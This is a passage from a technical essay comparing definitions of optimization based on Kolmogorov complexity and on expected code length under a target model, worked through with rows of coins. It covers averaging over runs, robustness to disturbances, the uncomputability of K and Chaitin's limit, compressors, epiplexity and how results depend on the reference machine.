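The opposite mistake occurs when a reliable process fails. Suppose a machine sets all 1,000 coins to heads in 999 runs out of 1,000, and otherwise jams and leaves them as tossed. When it jams, the complexity of the row is about 1,000 bits before and after, so under the state-complexity definition, no optimization has occurred. Under the 0.99 model, the machine's expected code length is 0.999 × 14.5 + 0.001 × 3,329, or about 17.8 bits. Using the machine instead of tossing the coins therefore lowers the expected code length by about 3,311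 bits, whether or not it jams on a particular run.

The 3,311 bits don't help someone who needed the coins to show heads today. The expected code length measures the quality of an arrangement for producing outcomes, and the code length of the actual row measures the outcome. We can reasonably ask about either, and M2 lets us calculate both.

What counts as luck also depends on how much θ includes. If θ specified the exact speed and spin of every coin, it would determine how they land, and M1(θ) would give probability 1 to a single row. The expected code length would equal the code length of that row, and moving from a θ that produces a jumble to one that produces 20 heads would count as optimization. We call the toss lucky because the thrower can't control those details, so we leave them out of θ, and M1(θ) spreads probability over the possible results. Luck doesn't arise in Altair's framework,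 because the state already includes every detail.

### Average complexity and entropy

Averaging K would fix the verdict on the lucky toss, since the average depends on M1 and M1 hasn't changed. But the average measures something different from the expected code length. For any distribution P that a program can compute,

H(P) ≤ average of K(x) under P ≤ H(P) + K(P) + O(1).

Grünwald and Vitányi prove this, and *Algorithmic Information Theory (Interestingness Part 1)* (2025) has a short version of the proof. Both halves use facts we already have:

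1. The shortest programs for the different states form a prefix code. No prefix code has an average length below the entropy, which gives the lower limit.
2. For every single state, K(x) ≤ log₂ 1/P(x) + K(P) + O(1). If we average both sides under P, the first term on the right becomes H(P) and the others stay as they are.

Compressing each state with its own shortest program works almost as well, on average, as knowing P and using the best code for it. The difference is at most the length of a description of P, plus a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi add that if the machine receives P in advance, the average complexity exceeds the entropy by only a constant.

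Wentworth's expected code length is the entropy of M1 plus the divergence of M1 from M2. By the coding theorem, average complexity equals, up to a constant, the expected code length with the universal distribution m as the target, so it is the same entropy plus the divergence of M1 from m. The theorem limits that divergence to K(M1) plus a constant. If the process is simple to describe, average complexity is therefore close to the entropy.

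The divergence from an ordinary target has no such limit. The next table includes the same worker as before, who leaves each of 1,000 coins showing heads with probability θ, and two more workers, one who usually leaves tails and one who always does. The target is the 0.99 model. All these outcome models are simple, so the average complexity is close to the entropy.

| Probability θ of heads | Entropy, and roughly the average K | Divergence from M2 | Expected code length |
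|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,644 | 6,644 |
| 0.1 | 469 | 5,512 | 5,981 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,329 | 3,329 |
| 0.9 | 469 | 208 | 677 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

Average complexity does not distinguish a worker who gets nine coins in ten right from one who gets nine in ten wrong. If the second worker improves from 10% right to 50%, the expected code length falls by 2,652 bits, but the average complexity rises by about 531 bits. An agent that minimized average complexity would favor simple, predictable outcomes, whatever they were.

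Leon Lang's review of *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* mentions a puzzle that applies to an agent that minimizes average complexity. Some theories hold that all people do is predict the world, but these theories leave unclear why people don't just sit in a dark room, which is very predictable. Lang tentatively suggested, though he wasn't sure he believed it, that people first predict a world they would like and then change the real one until the prediction is correct. In Wentworth's terms, those people have an M2. This agent has no target apart from m, so it would stay in the dark room.

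### A process that always ends at r

For complex processes, the K(P) term can be much larger than the entropy. Suppose a person always turns the coins over until they match yesterday's record, r, whatever row they start from. The outcome model gives r probability 1, so its entropy is zero, but the average complexity is K(r), about 1,000 bits.

Grünwald and Vitányi discuss this kind of case because it seems to contradict the theorem. The two are consistent because the distribution is itself complex. Given a program for P, we can compute the probability of each row in turn until we find r, the row with probability 1. So K(P) is at least about 1,000 bits, and the theorem's upper limit is high enough to allow this case.

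A process that always ends at all heads also has zero entropy, and its average complexity is small. The two processes are equally reliable, but one scores 1,000 bits worse on average complexity because its target takes longer to describe. They score the same under the expected-code definition, provided we measure each with a model built around its own target.

The true average can be far below the upper limit that includes K(P). Suppose the person has 16 unrelated records and picks one at random each day. The entropy is 4 bits, and a description of the whole process takes about 16,000 bits because it must contain every record. The theorem allows an average complexity of up to about 16,004 bits. The actual average is about 1,000 bits, since a program for one day's row needs only that day's record. A machine that already has the 16 records needs only 4 bits and a fixed instruction.

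### Ten runs instead of one

A single row that matches r looks like a careless toss, but ten such rows do not. Neither Altair nor Wentworth makes the following calculation, which uses only the definition of K and the theorem on averages.

Suppose we toss the coins ten times and let the person work until finished after each toss. The joint complexity of the ten finished rows is the length of the shortest program that prints them all. If every row is r, the program can store r once and print it ten times, so the joint complexity is at most about 1,000 bits plus a constant. It can't be much less, because a short addition would make the program print r just once, and printing r takes about 1,000 bits. If the ten rows are unrelated, they are like one random toss of 10,000 coins, and their joint complexity is about 10,000 bits.

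These numbers can be defined without M1 or any other probability distribution. The starting rows must differ, though, because if the coins showed r from the beginning, we would get ten copies of r without anyone touching them. The ten tossed rows have a joint complexity of about 10,000 bits before the person starts, and the finished rows have about 1,000. If we treat the ten rows as one large system and apply Altair's formula to it, the person has achieved 9,000 bits of optimization. With only one run, the formula gave about zero.

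The improvement follows from the theorem, because the entropy of T independent runs is T times the entropy of one run. Their average joint complexity therefore lies between T × H(M1) and T × H(M1) + K(M1) + K(T) + O(1), where K(T) is the complexity of the number of runs. The length of the process's description, K(M1), appears only once in this sum, so its share per run shrinks as T grows. For the person who always reaches r, the joint complexity per run is about 1,000 bits after one run, 100 after ten and 10 after a hundred, and it approaches the entropy, which is zero.

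Ruffini gives a similar result for one long record instead of many separate runs. The record must come from a stationary ergodic source, meaning that the source's statistics stay the same over time and can be recovered from any sufficiently long record. With probability 1, and under some conditions on computability, the record's complexity divided by its length approaches the source's entropy per symbol as the record grows.

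Repetition also corrects the results for luck and failure. If somebody tosses 20 coins ten times and gets all heads once, the joint complexity is about 180 bits instead of 200, so the lucky toss now saves only 2 bits per run. If the person working toward r is interrupted in one run out of ten and leaves the coins as they were tossed, the program must store one more row and say which run it belongs to. The joint complexity rises to about 2,000 bits, but the fall is still about 8,000 bits. For the machine that jams once in 1,000 runs, the joint complexity approaches about 1 bit per run.

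Joint complexity doesn't show whether anyone wanted the outcome, though. A person who misreads the record and always sets every coin to the opposite of r also scores 9,000 bits. The method also requires the target to stay the same. If the person sets ten locks with ten unrelated keys, every run succeeds, but the finished rows have a joint complexity of 10,000 bits. We can detect the success by giving the machine the keys as an extra input, as we did with yesterday's record.

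### Robustness to disturbances

Flint's description of an optimizing system also requires the system to move toward its target from different starting points and despite disturbances along the way. For example, two workers might both produce r. One checks each coin against the record and turns it over if it is wrong. The other follows a fixed list of which coins to turn, without ever looking at them. The list was written for one particular starting row, and following it from that row produces exactly r.

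If the coins start in that row, both workers have the same starting state and the same final state, so no formula that compares only those two states can distinguish the workers, whether it uses K or a code for M2.

The worker who checks the coins still reaches r when the starting rows are tossed at random. The worker with the list reverses the same coins every time, which turns one random row into another. After ten runs, the first worker's final rows have a joint complexity of about 1,000 bits, and the second worker's have about 10,000. Under the 0.99 model built around r, the expected code length per row is 14.5 bits for the first worker and 3,329 bits for the second.

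Smaller disturbances produce smaller differences. Suppose the coins always start in the row for which the list works, but in each run a stranger secretly turns over five random coins. The worker who checks the coins afterwards corrects all five, but the worker with the list leaves five wrong, which raises the code length of the final row from 14.5 to about 48 bits. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five coins out of 1,000, so each run adds about 43 bits to the joint complexity, and the total for ten runs is about 1,430 bits instead of 1,000.

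The expected-code definition captures this difference only if M1 includes the disturbances. If M1 assumes that the coins always start in the right row and nobody touches them, both workers have an expected code length of 14.5 bits. Wentworth requires an optimizer to improve many different values of θ, but if θ describes only the worker's choices, this requirement doesn't cover a stranger who interferes with the coins. To apply the state-complexity definition, we have to cause the disturbances or wait for them, and then collect the results.

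According to Yudkowsky, it is useful to talk about optimization when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, and it adds nothing to say that the coin wants to. When a stranger interferes with the worker who checks the coins, we can't predict which coins the worker will turn over, but we can still predict that the row will end up as r. With the other worker, we can predict every step from the list, but we can't predict the final row unless we know what the stranger did.

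A long record of one system can take the place of separate runs. In Ruffini's example of a home thermostat, the recorded temperature stays close to a regular cycle when the thermostat is on, so the record has a shorter code than it would without the thermostat. A record can also show the work of the person who guards a row of heads, which we missed when we compared the row only before and after. If the guard turns back any disturbed coins every evening and then writes down the row, a month of records is 30 identical rows of heads. Without the guard, every coin that a stranger turns over adds about 10 bits to the record. The guard's work therefore lowers the complexity of the history, but to measure the reduction we need to know or estimate what the unguarded record would have been.

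## What can be computed, estimated or proved

Some of the Kolmogorov complexities in the earlier tables are upper bounds, for which we could write the program. The others are figures for a typical toss, obtained by counting programs. None is a calculated value of K for a particular row of coins, because no general method of calculating K exists. We can calculate an expected code length as a sum once we have M1 and M2, but getting the two models also takes work.

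### Why no program computes K

An argument based on the Berry paradox shows that no algorithm can compute K(x) for every string x. The obvious method, running all programs in order of length and stopping at the first one that prints x, fails because some programs run forever and no general test identifies them.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective*, trace the paradox to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. Consider the first binary string that no description of less than 1,000 bits can single out. Their English wording of that phrase has 106 characters, which take 742 bits at 7 bits each. So a description of 742 bits singles out a string that supposedly has no description under 1,000. In ordinary language this only shows that "description" is too vague a word. If descriptions are programs, it becomes a proof:

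1. Suppose some program computes K(x) for every string x.
2. We can use it inside a search program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one with complexity at least n.
3. The search program consists of c bits of fixed instructions and the number n, so its length is about c + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits.
4. The printed string therefore has at most this complexity. But the search only prints a string with complexity at least n, and for large n the two limits contradict each other.

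For example, if the fixed instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, a program of about 10,030 bits would print a string whose shortest program has at least 1,000,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so the program in the first step can't exist.

By the same search argument, no program can compute an unbounded lower bound on K. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff credit this stronger result to Kolmogorov. A program can still contain a table of the correct values of K for finitely many strings.

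### Approaching K from above

We can compute upper bounds on K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure that takes every program no longer than the one that lists the digits of x, runs each for t steps, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As t grows, the recorded length never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But we can't tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. For any fixed t and margin of error, the recorded length exceeds K(x) by more than that margin for infinitely many strings x.

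Vitányi also reports that a program can take x and produce a list of candidates guaranteed to include a description of x whose length is within a constant of the shortest. The length of the list grows only as the square of the length of x. Picking the right candidate is difficult because the shorter ones may never halt.

*Extending Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) proves that an algorithm that estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of 2^n different strings will very probably be wrong by about n/2 bits for at least one of them, apart from a logarithmic term and a constant that depends on the algorithm. This holds even if the algorithm uses random numbers.

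The state-complexity definition needs the difference between two complexities, which is harder to estimate than either one. Suppose we estimate K for the states before and after by searching for short programs that produce them. Each estimate can only be too high, but the estimated fall in K can be too high or too low. More computing may move it either way, because finding a shorter program for the earlier state shrinks the estimated fall and finding one for the later state increases it.

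### A fall that nobody can prove

Chaitin showed in the 1970s that there is a limit to how complex we can prove a particular state to be, even if we look for a proof for that one state instead of a general method. His theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof from which a program can list all the theorems. If all the theorems are true, there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, although this is true of all but finitely many strings.

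The proof uses another search, in which a program lists the formal system's theorems until it finds one of the form K(x) > n for some string x, and then prints x. The program contains a description of the formal system, some fixed instructions and the number n. If n is larger than the program's length in bits, the printed string has a program shorter than n bits, so the theorem is false. The limit L is therefore roughly the complexity of the formal system, up to a constant, as *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) puts it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Chaitin's estimate that L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

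This also limits proofs of optimization. Suppose we could prove that

K(x before) − K(x after) > d.

A proof that complexity fell by more than d would also prove that K(x before) > d, because K(x after) can't be negative. If d is L or more, Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof. So no formal system can prove a fall in complexity greater than its own fixed limit L, however large the real fall is.

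In the example of the wiped disk, the complexity fell by almost 4 billion bits because we assumed that the shortest description of the photographs takes 4 billion bits. It is easy to prove that the wiped disk is simple, because we can write the short program that prints its zeros. But to prove that the complexity fell by that much, the owner of a real disk would also have to prove that the photographs had no shorter description, which is impossible.

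The complexity of a row of 1,000 coins can't be much more than 1,000 bits, so it may be below the limit. In that case, the theorem doesn't rule out a proof that the row's complexity is above 900 bits. But to prove this, we would have to show that none of as many as 2^900 shorter programs prints the row, and some of them may run for an enormous time before they print anything.

Proving that little optimization has occurred is much easier. When someone turns a row of coins from all tails to all heads, a short program can print each arrangement, so the complexity can't have changed by more than about 18 bits plus a constant.

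### What a coin toss guarantees

If we know that the first state came from tossing fair coins, the earlier count of short programs gives a lower limit on its complexity that is very probably correct. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of all strings of n digits have complexity n − c or more.

Suppose someone fills a disk with 8 billion coin tosses and then overwrites it with zeros. The chance that the coin tosses had complexity below 8 billion minus 30 bits is less than one in a billion. The zeros have a program of about 44 bits plus a constant. So, except with probability less than one in a billion, the complexity fell by at least 8 billion minus 74 bits, minus the constant. This is consistent with Chaitin's theorem, which limits what can be proved about an individual string, because the claim is only that the method rarely gives a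 wrong answer.

But the word "chance" refers to a probability distribution over first states, here the uniform one. We can extend the guarantee to a first state drawn from any distribution P:

K(x) ≥ log₂ 1/P(x) − c, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−c).

This is because the inequality fails only for strings with P(x) < 2^(−c) × 2^(−K(x)). By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1, so these strings have a total probability of at most 2^(−c).

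The lower limit for the first state is thus its Shannon code length under a model P of where it came from. Altair's formula needs no probabilities, but this guarantee of a large fall in complexity depends on them. Nobody has an exact P for photographs, and the guarantee fails if P is wrong. Suppose 1,000 coins show the first 1,000 binary digits of π, and someone mistakes them for a random toss. If the coins are then all turned to heads, that person will report a fall of more than 900 bits, although the complexity has hardly changed.

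### What the expected-code definition costs

Wentworth's definition avoids these obstacles only if the target model M2 is computable. If M2 is the universal distribution m, all the difficulties with K return. For the 0.99 model, computing a row's code length only requires counting its tails.

Other target models take more work. Suppose a person's utility for a row depends on every pair of coins, with a different reward for each pair that matches. There are 499,500 pairs, so a computer can find the utility of one row almost instantly. But to turn the utilities into probabilities, we need the normalizing sum Z, which has a term for each of the 2^1000 possible rows. Some reward tables allow shortcuts, but no known fast method works for all of them.

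Fortunately, we can compare two choices without Z. Since L(θ) = log₂ Z − α × (expected utility under θ), we get

L(θ) − L(θ′) = α × (expected utility under θ′ − expected utility under θ).

Z is the same for both choices, so it cancels. We still need it to find the code length of a single state, or to decide which of two target models describes a state in fewer bits. Searching for a likely target therefore still takes a lot of computation, even when measuring progress towards a known target takes little. Z is at least computable in principle if the set of states is finite and a program can calculate their utilities.

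The outcome model M1 is usually a bigger practical problem. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the true distribution is often unknown, may be uncomputable, and may not even exist. If a worker arranges coins repeatedly, we can estimate the expected code length without reconstructing M1 by averaging the code lengths of the finished rows. For tossed coins and the 0.99 target, single rows vary by about 105 bits around the average of 3,329, so the average of 100 rows is typically within about 10 bits of that figure. For the worker who gets nine coins in ten right, it is within about 6 bits of 677. One hundred rows of each kind are therefore enough to measure the improvement of about 2,650 bits to within a dozen or so.

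We can get a better estimate if we assume that the coins are independent and have the same probability of tails, because each coin is then a separate observation. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use the Chernoff bounds to estimate how often a loaded die shows a six. By those bounds, the probability that the observed frequency is off by more than a given amount shrinks exponentially with the number of throws. A hundred rows from our worker contain 100,000 coins, and the chance that the frequency of tails is more than one percentage point away from the true 10% is less than one in 100 trillion.

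Rare failures are harder to detect. The machine that jams once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test runs without a jam, in which case we would estimate its expected code length as 14.5 bits instead of 17.8. The error is small here because a jam leaves a row with a code of only about 3,329 bits. If some disaster had an extremely long code under M2, the average could depend almost entirely on an event that never occurred in testing. We also can't sample the results of a choice that nobody has made, so we need a simulation or a theory of how the system works to estimate them.

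Splitting the expected code length into entropy and divergence requires knowing more about M1 than estimating the average does. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) studies how hard it is to learn a whole distribution from samples. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to s, where s bits are enough to describe a fast program that generates the samples. Finding the distribution from those samples is the hard part. The paper's fast learning algorithm depends on the unproven assumption that a large class of search problems is easy on average. The paper also cites a proof that any fast learner for all such distributions could break one-way functions, the easy-to-compute but hard-to-reverse functions that modern cryptography relies on.

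### A compressor is also a target model

Researchers often estimate Kolmogorov complexity (K) by running an ordinary compression program, such as gzip, and measuring the output. If the compressor is lossless and the compressed file is self-delimiting, the length of the file plus the length of the decompressor is an upper limit on K, since the two together make a program that prints the original. Vitányi considers the approximation reasonable for natural data if its regularities are of the kind a good compressor finds. According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), standard compressors should do well if the source of the data has very limited computing ability, but badly if it can produce many pseudorandom patterns.

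A fixed compressor approximates K, but like any code it also defines a probability model, Q(x) = 2^(−l(x)), rescaled if necessary, where l(x) is the length of the compressed output for x. Measuring optimization by compressed size therefore applies the expected-code definition to single states, with Q as the target model.

We can see what such a target looks like by building a simple compressor for 1,000 coins. It records which side the first coin shows, then the length of each run of coins showing the same side. It writes each length in binary, preceded by one fewer 0 than the length has binary digits, so that a decoder can tell where the number ends. A run of 1 coin takes 1 bit, a run of 2 or 3 takes 3 bits, and a run of 1,000 takes 19 bits.

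| Row | Compressed length in bits |
|---|---|
| All heads | 20 |
| All tails | 20 |
| Alternating | 1,001 |
| Typical toss | about 1,135 |

Changing an alternating row to all heads shortens its code by 981 bits under this model, although its Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes. An agent that minimized compressed length under this model would therefore aim for long runs. A compressor that also looked for repeated blocks would give the alternating row a short code, and most of the 981-bit saving would disappear. Choosing a compressor therefore means choosing M2, even for someone who only wants a convenient estimate of K.

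Li and Vitanyi present the minimum description length principle as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's uncomputable method. With a limited set of models, it detects only the patterns those models can describe, and we have to choose the models in advance. Suppose the only models allowed are the sets of rows of 1,000 coins with a given number of heads. A row with 900 heads takes about 474 bits, but a row that alternates between heads and tails takes about 1,005, as if it were random. The alternating row gets a short description if we also allow models in which each coin depends on the previous one.

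Researchers have also tried to approximate the universal distribution directly. They run very large numbers of small Turing machines, record how often each string appears, and use the coding theorem to convert the frequencies into complexities. Vitányi objects that the theorem has an unknown constant, which he expects to be much larger than 100 bits, while the estimated complexities are below about 20. The results may be useful for other purposes, but they don't establish the value of K.

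### Limiting the running time

K is uncomputable because programs can run for any length of time. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It is computable, because we can run every program of suitable length for t steps. Chaitin's limit doesn't apply to K^t(x), since the completed calculation is a proof of its value. For 1,000 coins, however, the calculation can mean running up to about 2^1000 programs.

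A fast, accurate way of estimating time-bounded complexity, K^t, would threaten cryptography. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Liu and Pass link this problem to pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The generator's output has low K^t because a short program can contain the seed and run the generator, while almost all strings of coin tosses have high K^t. A fast, accurate estimate would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses.

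The proof has to rule out an algorithm that correctly estimates the complexity of most strings but is wrong about every pseudorandom one, which is possible if pseudorandom strings are rare enough. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that stretches its seed only slightly, so that its outputs make up a noticeable share of all strings. An algorithm that failed on them would then fail too often overall. As Hirahara and Nanashima summarize the result, there is a fast average-case algorithm for time-bounded complexity exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

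Even the exact value of K^t could differ greatly from K. Hirahara and Nanashima note that the gap can be almost as large as the length of the string when a short program exists but takes too long to run. Measuring optimization with K^t therefore requires choosing t, and a change that is a large improvement under one value of t may be no improvement under another.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues limit running time differently. They consider only probability models that can, within a time limit T, both draw samples and calculate the probability of any given string. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a table of utilities doesn't qualify if its normalizing sum takes too long to compute. For a random variable X, which may be a whole dataset, they choose the program P that minimizes

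(length of P) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The length of the best program is the epiplexity of X, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

An experiment with cellular automata illustrates the difference. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together by a simple rule based on neighboring cells. Finzi and colleagues applied three such rules for 48 steps to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, prediction soon became easy, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, the models learned nothing, so time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54, the models kept improving slowly, which indicates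 high epiplexity with a moderate amount of randomness remaining. A short program computes the final row from the first under any of these rules, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them.

A fall in epiplexity would be a poor definition of optimization. A careless toss and a row of all heads both have low epiplexity, since a tiny program can describe either "toss every coin" or "all heads". Turning the careless toss into all heads instead reduces the time-bounded entropy, by about 1,000 bits. The sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy is a more natural replacement for K.

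The sum also accounts for repetition much as joint complexity did. For ten rows arranged to match r, the best model contains r, so the epiplexity is about 1,000 bits and the entropy is almost zero. The ten original tosses have almost no epiplexity and an entropy of 10,000 bits. Unlike Altair's formula, this approach needs an outcome model, because both quantities are averages over a distribution.

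Finding the best program is not feasible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Their faster method records how many bits the network needs to encode each new piece of data during training and adds up the excess over what the finished network would need. They acknowledge that this isn't rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference needn't be an upper limit on anything. Estimates of a fall in K have the same flaw. Their more rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The faster one typically gives figures several times larger, although the two usually rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally provides a signal that is quick to compute for each batch of training data, which a system would need to optimize epiplexity directly.

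### A thousand bits from a short seed

Pseudorandom strings are the hardest test for these stand-ins. Suppose we toss 128 coins to get a seed, stretch it into 1,000 binary digits with a cryptographic generator, and copy the digits onto a row of coins. The generator can work by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key, as the software library JAX does.

A program that prints the row needs only the 128-bit seed and the generator, which takes a fixed number of bits, g. So K is at most about 128 + g. For a row this short, g could cancel much of the saving. But the same generator and seed could also produce a million digits, and this bound would rise only by the few bits needed to state the new length.

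The row looks random to anyone without the seed. Trying every seed would take up to 2^128 attempts, which would last about 10 trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any secure generator, the time-bounded entropy of the output is within a few bits of its length and the epiplexity is close to a constant. Their theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, and it covers long seeds in general, not 128-bit seeds in particular.

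| Measure | Pseudorandom row | Typical toss |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | at most about 128 + g | about 1,000 |
| Time-bounded complexity, with enough time to run the generator | at most about 128 + g | about 1,000 |
| Entropy of the process | at most 128 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary compressor | about 1,000 or more | about 1,000 or more |
| Time-bounded entropy | close to 1,000 | about 1,000 |
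| Code length, target all heads | about 3,329 | about 3,329 |

K^t can be low even when observers can't detect the structure in the outputs, because its time limit applies only to running the short program, and finding that program can take far longer. Time-bounded entropy matches what observers can detect, because its model must assign probabilities to the outputs without being given the seed.

Encryption causes a similar disagreement about the disk of photographs. Suppose an intruder encrypts the entire disk with a 128-bit key, and the owner can't recover the photographs without it. The disk's complexity can rise by only about 128 bits plus a constant, because a program can recreate the photographs from their shortest description and encrypt them again with the key. By the state-complexity definition, the disk has therefore barely changed. An ordinary compressor, which might have reduced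 the original photographs to 5 billion bits, now needs about 8 billion.

In the earlier lock example, suppose a locksmith chooses a key of 1,000 digits, and someone turns over coins in a row of tossed coins until the row matches the key. If the locksmith tossed coins to make the key, this work counts as no optimization under the state-complexity definition, as with r. If the locksmith used the generator, the complexity falls by at least about 872 − g bits. The person does the same work in both cases, and no feasible test of the finished row could distinguish the two kinds of key without the seed. Under a 0.99 model built around the key, the code length falls by about 3,315 bits in both cases.

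## How much depends on the reference machine, and how much on the model

Nearly every Kolmogorov complexity in the examples so far includes an unspecified constant that depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes each complexity by only a limited amount. But under the state-complexity definition, whether optimization has occurred depends on the sign of the difference between two complexities, and a limited change can still reverse that sign.

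### Translating between machines

Let U and V be two universal machines with self-delimiting programs. Because U is universal, there is a fixed string s that makes it imitate V. When U reads s followed by a program for V, it does whatever V would do with that program. Let a be the length of s. The shortest program that makes V print x has K_V(x) bits, and if we put s in front of it, the result makes U print x. Therefore

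K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a.

The same argument works in the other direction. If b is the length of a string that makes V imitate U, then K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b. So K_U(x) − K_V(x) lies between −b and a for every string x, and neither bound depends on x. This is the invariance theorem. Grünwald and Vitányi want to be able to say that one object is more complex than another, and they think the theorem makes complexity a property of the object itself, "at least to a large extent".

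We might hope that the constant would cancel when we subtract one complexity from another, as K(M2) did. It doesn't, because the gap between the machines can be different for the two states. It could be as high as a for the earlier state and as low as −b for the later one. If F is the fall in complexity on each machine, all we can say is that

|F_U − F_V| ≤ a + b.

A fall on one machine therefore guarantees a fall on the other only if it is larger than a + b. Suppose a is 400 bits and b is 200. If the fall on U is 700 bits, the fall on V is at least 100. If the fall on U is 500 bits, the change on V could be anything from a rise of 100 bits to a fall of 1,100.

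How much the choice of language matters depends on the size of the system. Suppose two programming languages each need 10,000 bits to imitate the other, so that a + b is 20,000. The complexity of the wiped disk fell by almost 4 billion bits, so 20,000 either way is negligible. But the complexity of a row of 1,000 coins can't fall by much more than 1,000 bits, so the theorem never guarantees that the two languages agree even on whether it rose or fell. They probably do agree, because ordinary languages don't have particular rows of coins built in, but that depends on how people design languages and doesn't follow from the theorem.

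### A row built into the machine

It is easy to design a universal machine that does have a row built in. Let V start by reading one digit of its program. If the digit is 0, V runs the rest of the program exactly as U does. If the digit is 1, V prints yesterday's record, r, and stops. V can do everything U can with one extra digit, so it is universal, and its programs are self-delimiting because U's are. The complexity of r on V is 1 bit, and every other string is one bit more complex than on U.

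Suppose that on U the row of all heads has a complexity of 50 bits, while r and a typical toss have complexities of 1,000 bits each. A negative number in the table means that complexity rises.

| Change to the row | Fall in complexity on U | Fall in complexity on V |
|---|---|---|
| Typical toss to all heads | 950 | 950 |
| Typical toss to r | 0 | 1,000 |
| All heads to r | −950 | 50 |

Setting the coins to the lock's key counts as optimization on V from either starting point, but on U it counts as either no optimization or the reverse of optimization.

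The two machines' values for the last change differ by 1,000 bits, which is almost as much as the theorem allows. A single digit makes V simulate U, so b is 1. To simulate V, U needs a string that contains r, so a is 1,000 bits plus some instructions. A better proof could not lower the general limit by more than a constant.

V is a poor measure of progress towards r because it shortens only r's description. If a person corrects the coins one at a time, the complexity on V stays at about 1,001 bits until the last coin is corrected, then drops to 1 bit.

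Nobody would choose V in good faith, but the theorem covers all universal machines, so excluding V requires a further rule about which machines are acceptable.

### When a constant changes the answer

A similar trick is useful in the theory of computation. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, studies plain complexity, for which programs don't have to mark their own end. A string counts as random if its plain complexity is at least its length. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. The question is whether an algorithm could solve it in time polynomial in the length of the input if it could look up, for any string, whether that string is random.

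Whether such an algorithm exists depends on the reference machine. Earlier work found a universal machine for which one exists, but Milovanov constructs another for which none does, even if the algorithm can look up whether any string's complexity is below any chosen number.

The new machine works in two modes, much like the one with r built in. It behaves like an ordinary universal machine when its input begins with a fixed number of zeros. When the input begins with a 1, it applies a special function that gives short programs to selected strings, which changes how many strings have complexity m or less. A fast solution to the halting problem would make it possible to find that number quickly by binary search. Milovanov designs the function so that every fast algorithm gets the number wrong for some m. The result is limited to fast algorithms because Kummer had shown that, on every universal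 machine, a slower algorithm can use the random strings to solve the halting problem.

So a property with a sharp threshold can depend heavily on the machine, even though switching machines changes each string's complexity by at most a constant. Altair's definition of optimization also has a sharp threshold, at zero, because any fall in complexity counts. The choice of machine can change the answer only when the change in complexity is close to zero. A fall of a billion bits is too large for the answer to differ between any two machines that can imitate each other with programs of ordinary length.

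### Supplying the goal openly

We can make r simple without changing the machine by supplying the record as an extra input, as we did when looking for structure in r. More generally, if a string g describes a goal, we can measure the conditional complexity K(x | g), which doesn't count the bits needed to specify g.

For a fixed g, supplying g as an input is the same as choosing a different reference machine. If we permanently attach g to U, the resulting machine is still universal, and the complexity of x on it is exactly K(x | g). Conversely, suppose g is a complete description of some machine V. A fixed instruction to imitate the machine described in the input lets U run any program for V. So K(x | g) is at most K_V(x) plus a constant that is the same for every V. If a machine makes some state simple, supplying the machine's description as an input therefore does so too, but explicitly.

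Conditional complexity also measures partial progress, as the next table shows for the goal r. The values are in bits and omit constants. The last column uses the target model in which each coin agrees with r with probability 0.99.

| State of the row | K(x) | K(x given r) | Code length, target r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arrangement r | 1,000 | 0 | 14.5 |
| r with ten coins wrong | 1,000 | 78 | 81 |
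| Every coin opposite to r | 1,000 | 0 | 6,644 |
| All heads | 18 | 0 | 3,329 |
| Typical toss | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,329 |

For rows close to r, conditional complexity behaves much like a code made for r, but it doesn't distinguish r from its opposite or from all heads. A program can always ignore the supplied goal g, so K(x | g) is never more than K(x) plus a constant. Supplying a goal can therefore only add to the set of simple states. It doesn't help someone who wants all heads over all tails, because both rows are already simple.

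Conditional complexity also shows why we can't exclude awkward machines by requiring the simplest one, since we need a reference machine to rank machines by simplicity. Measured on U, the machine with r attached is complex, because a description of it must include r. Measured on the machine with r attached, its own description is short, because programs there can read r without containing it.

### How closely a machine can imitate a target model

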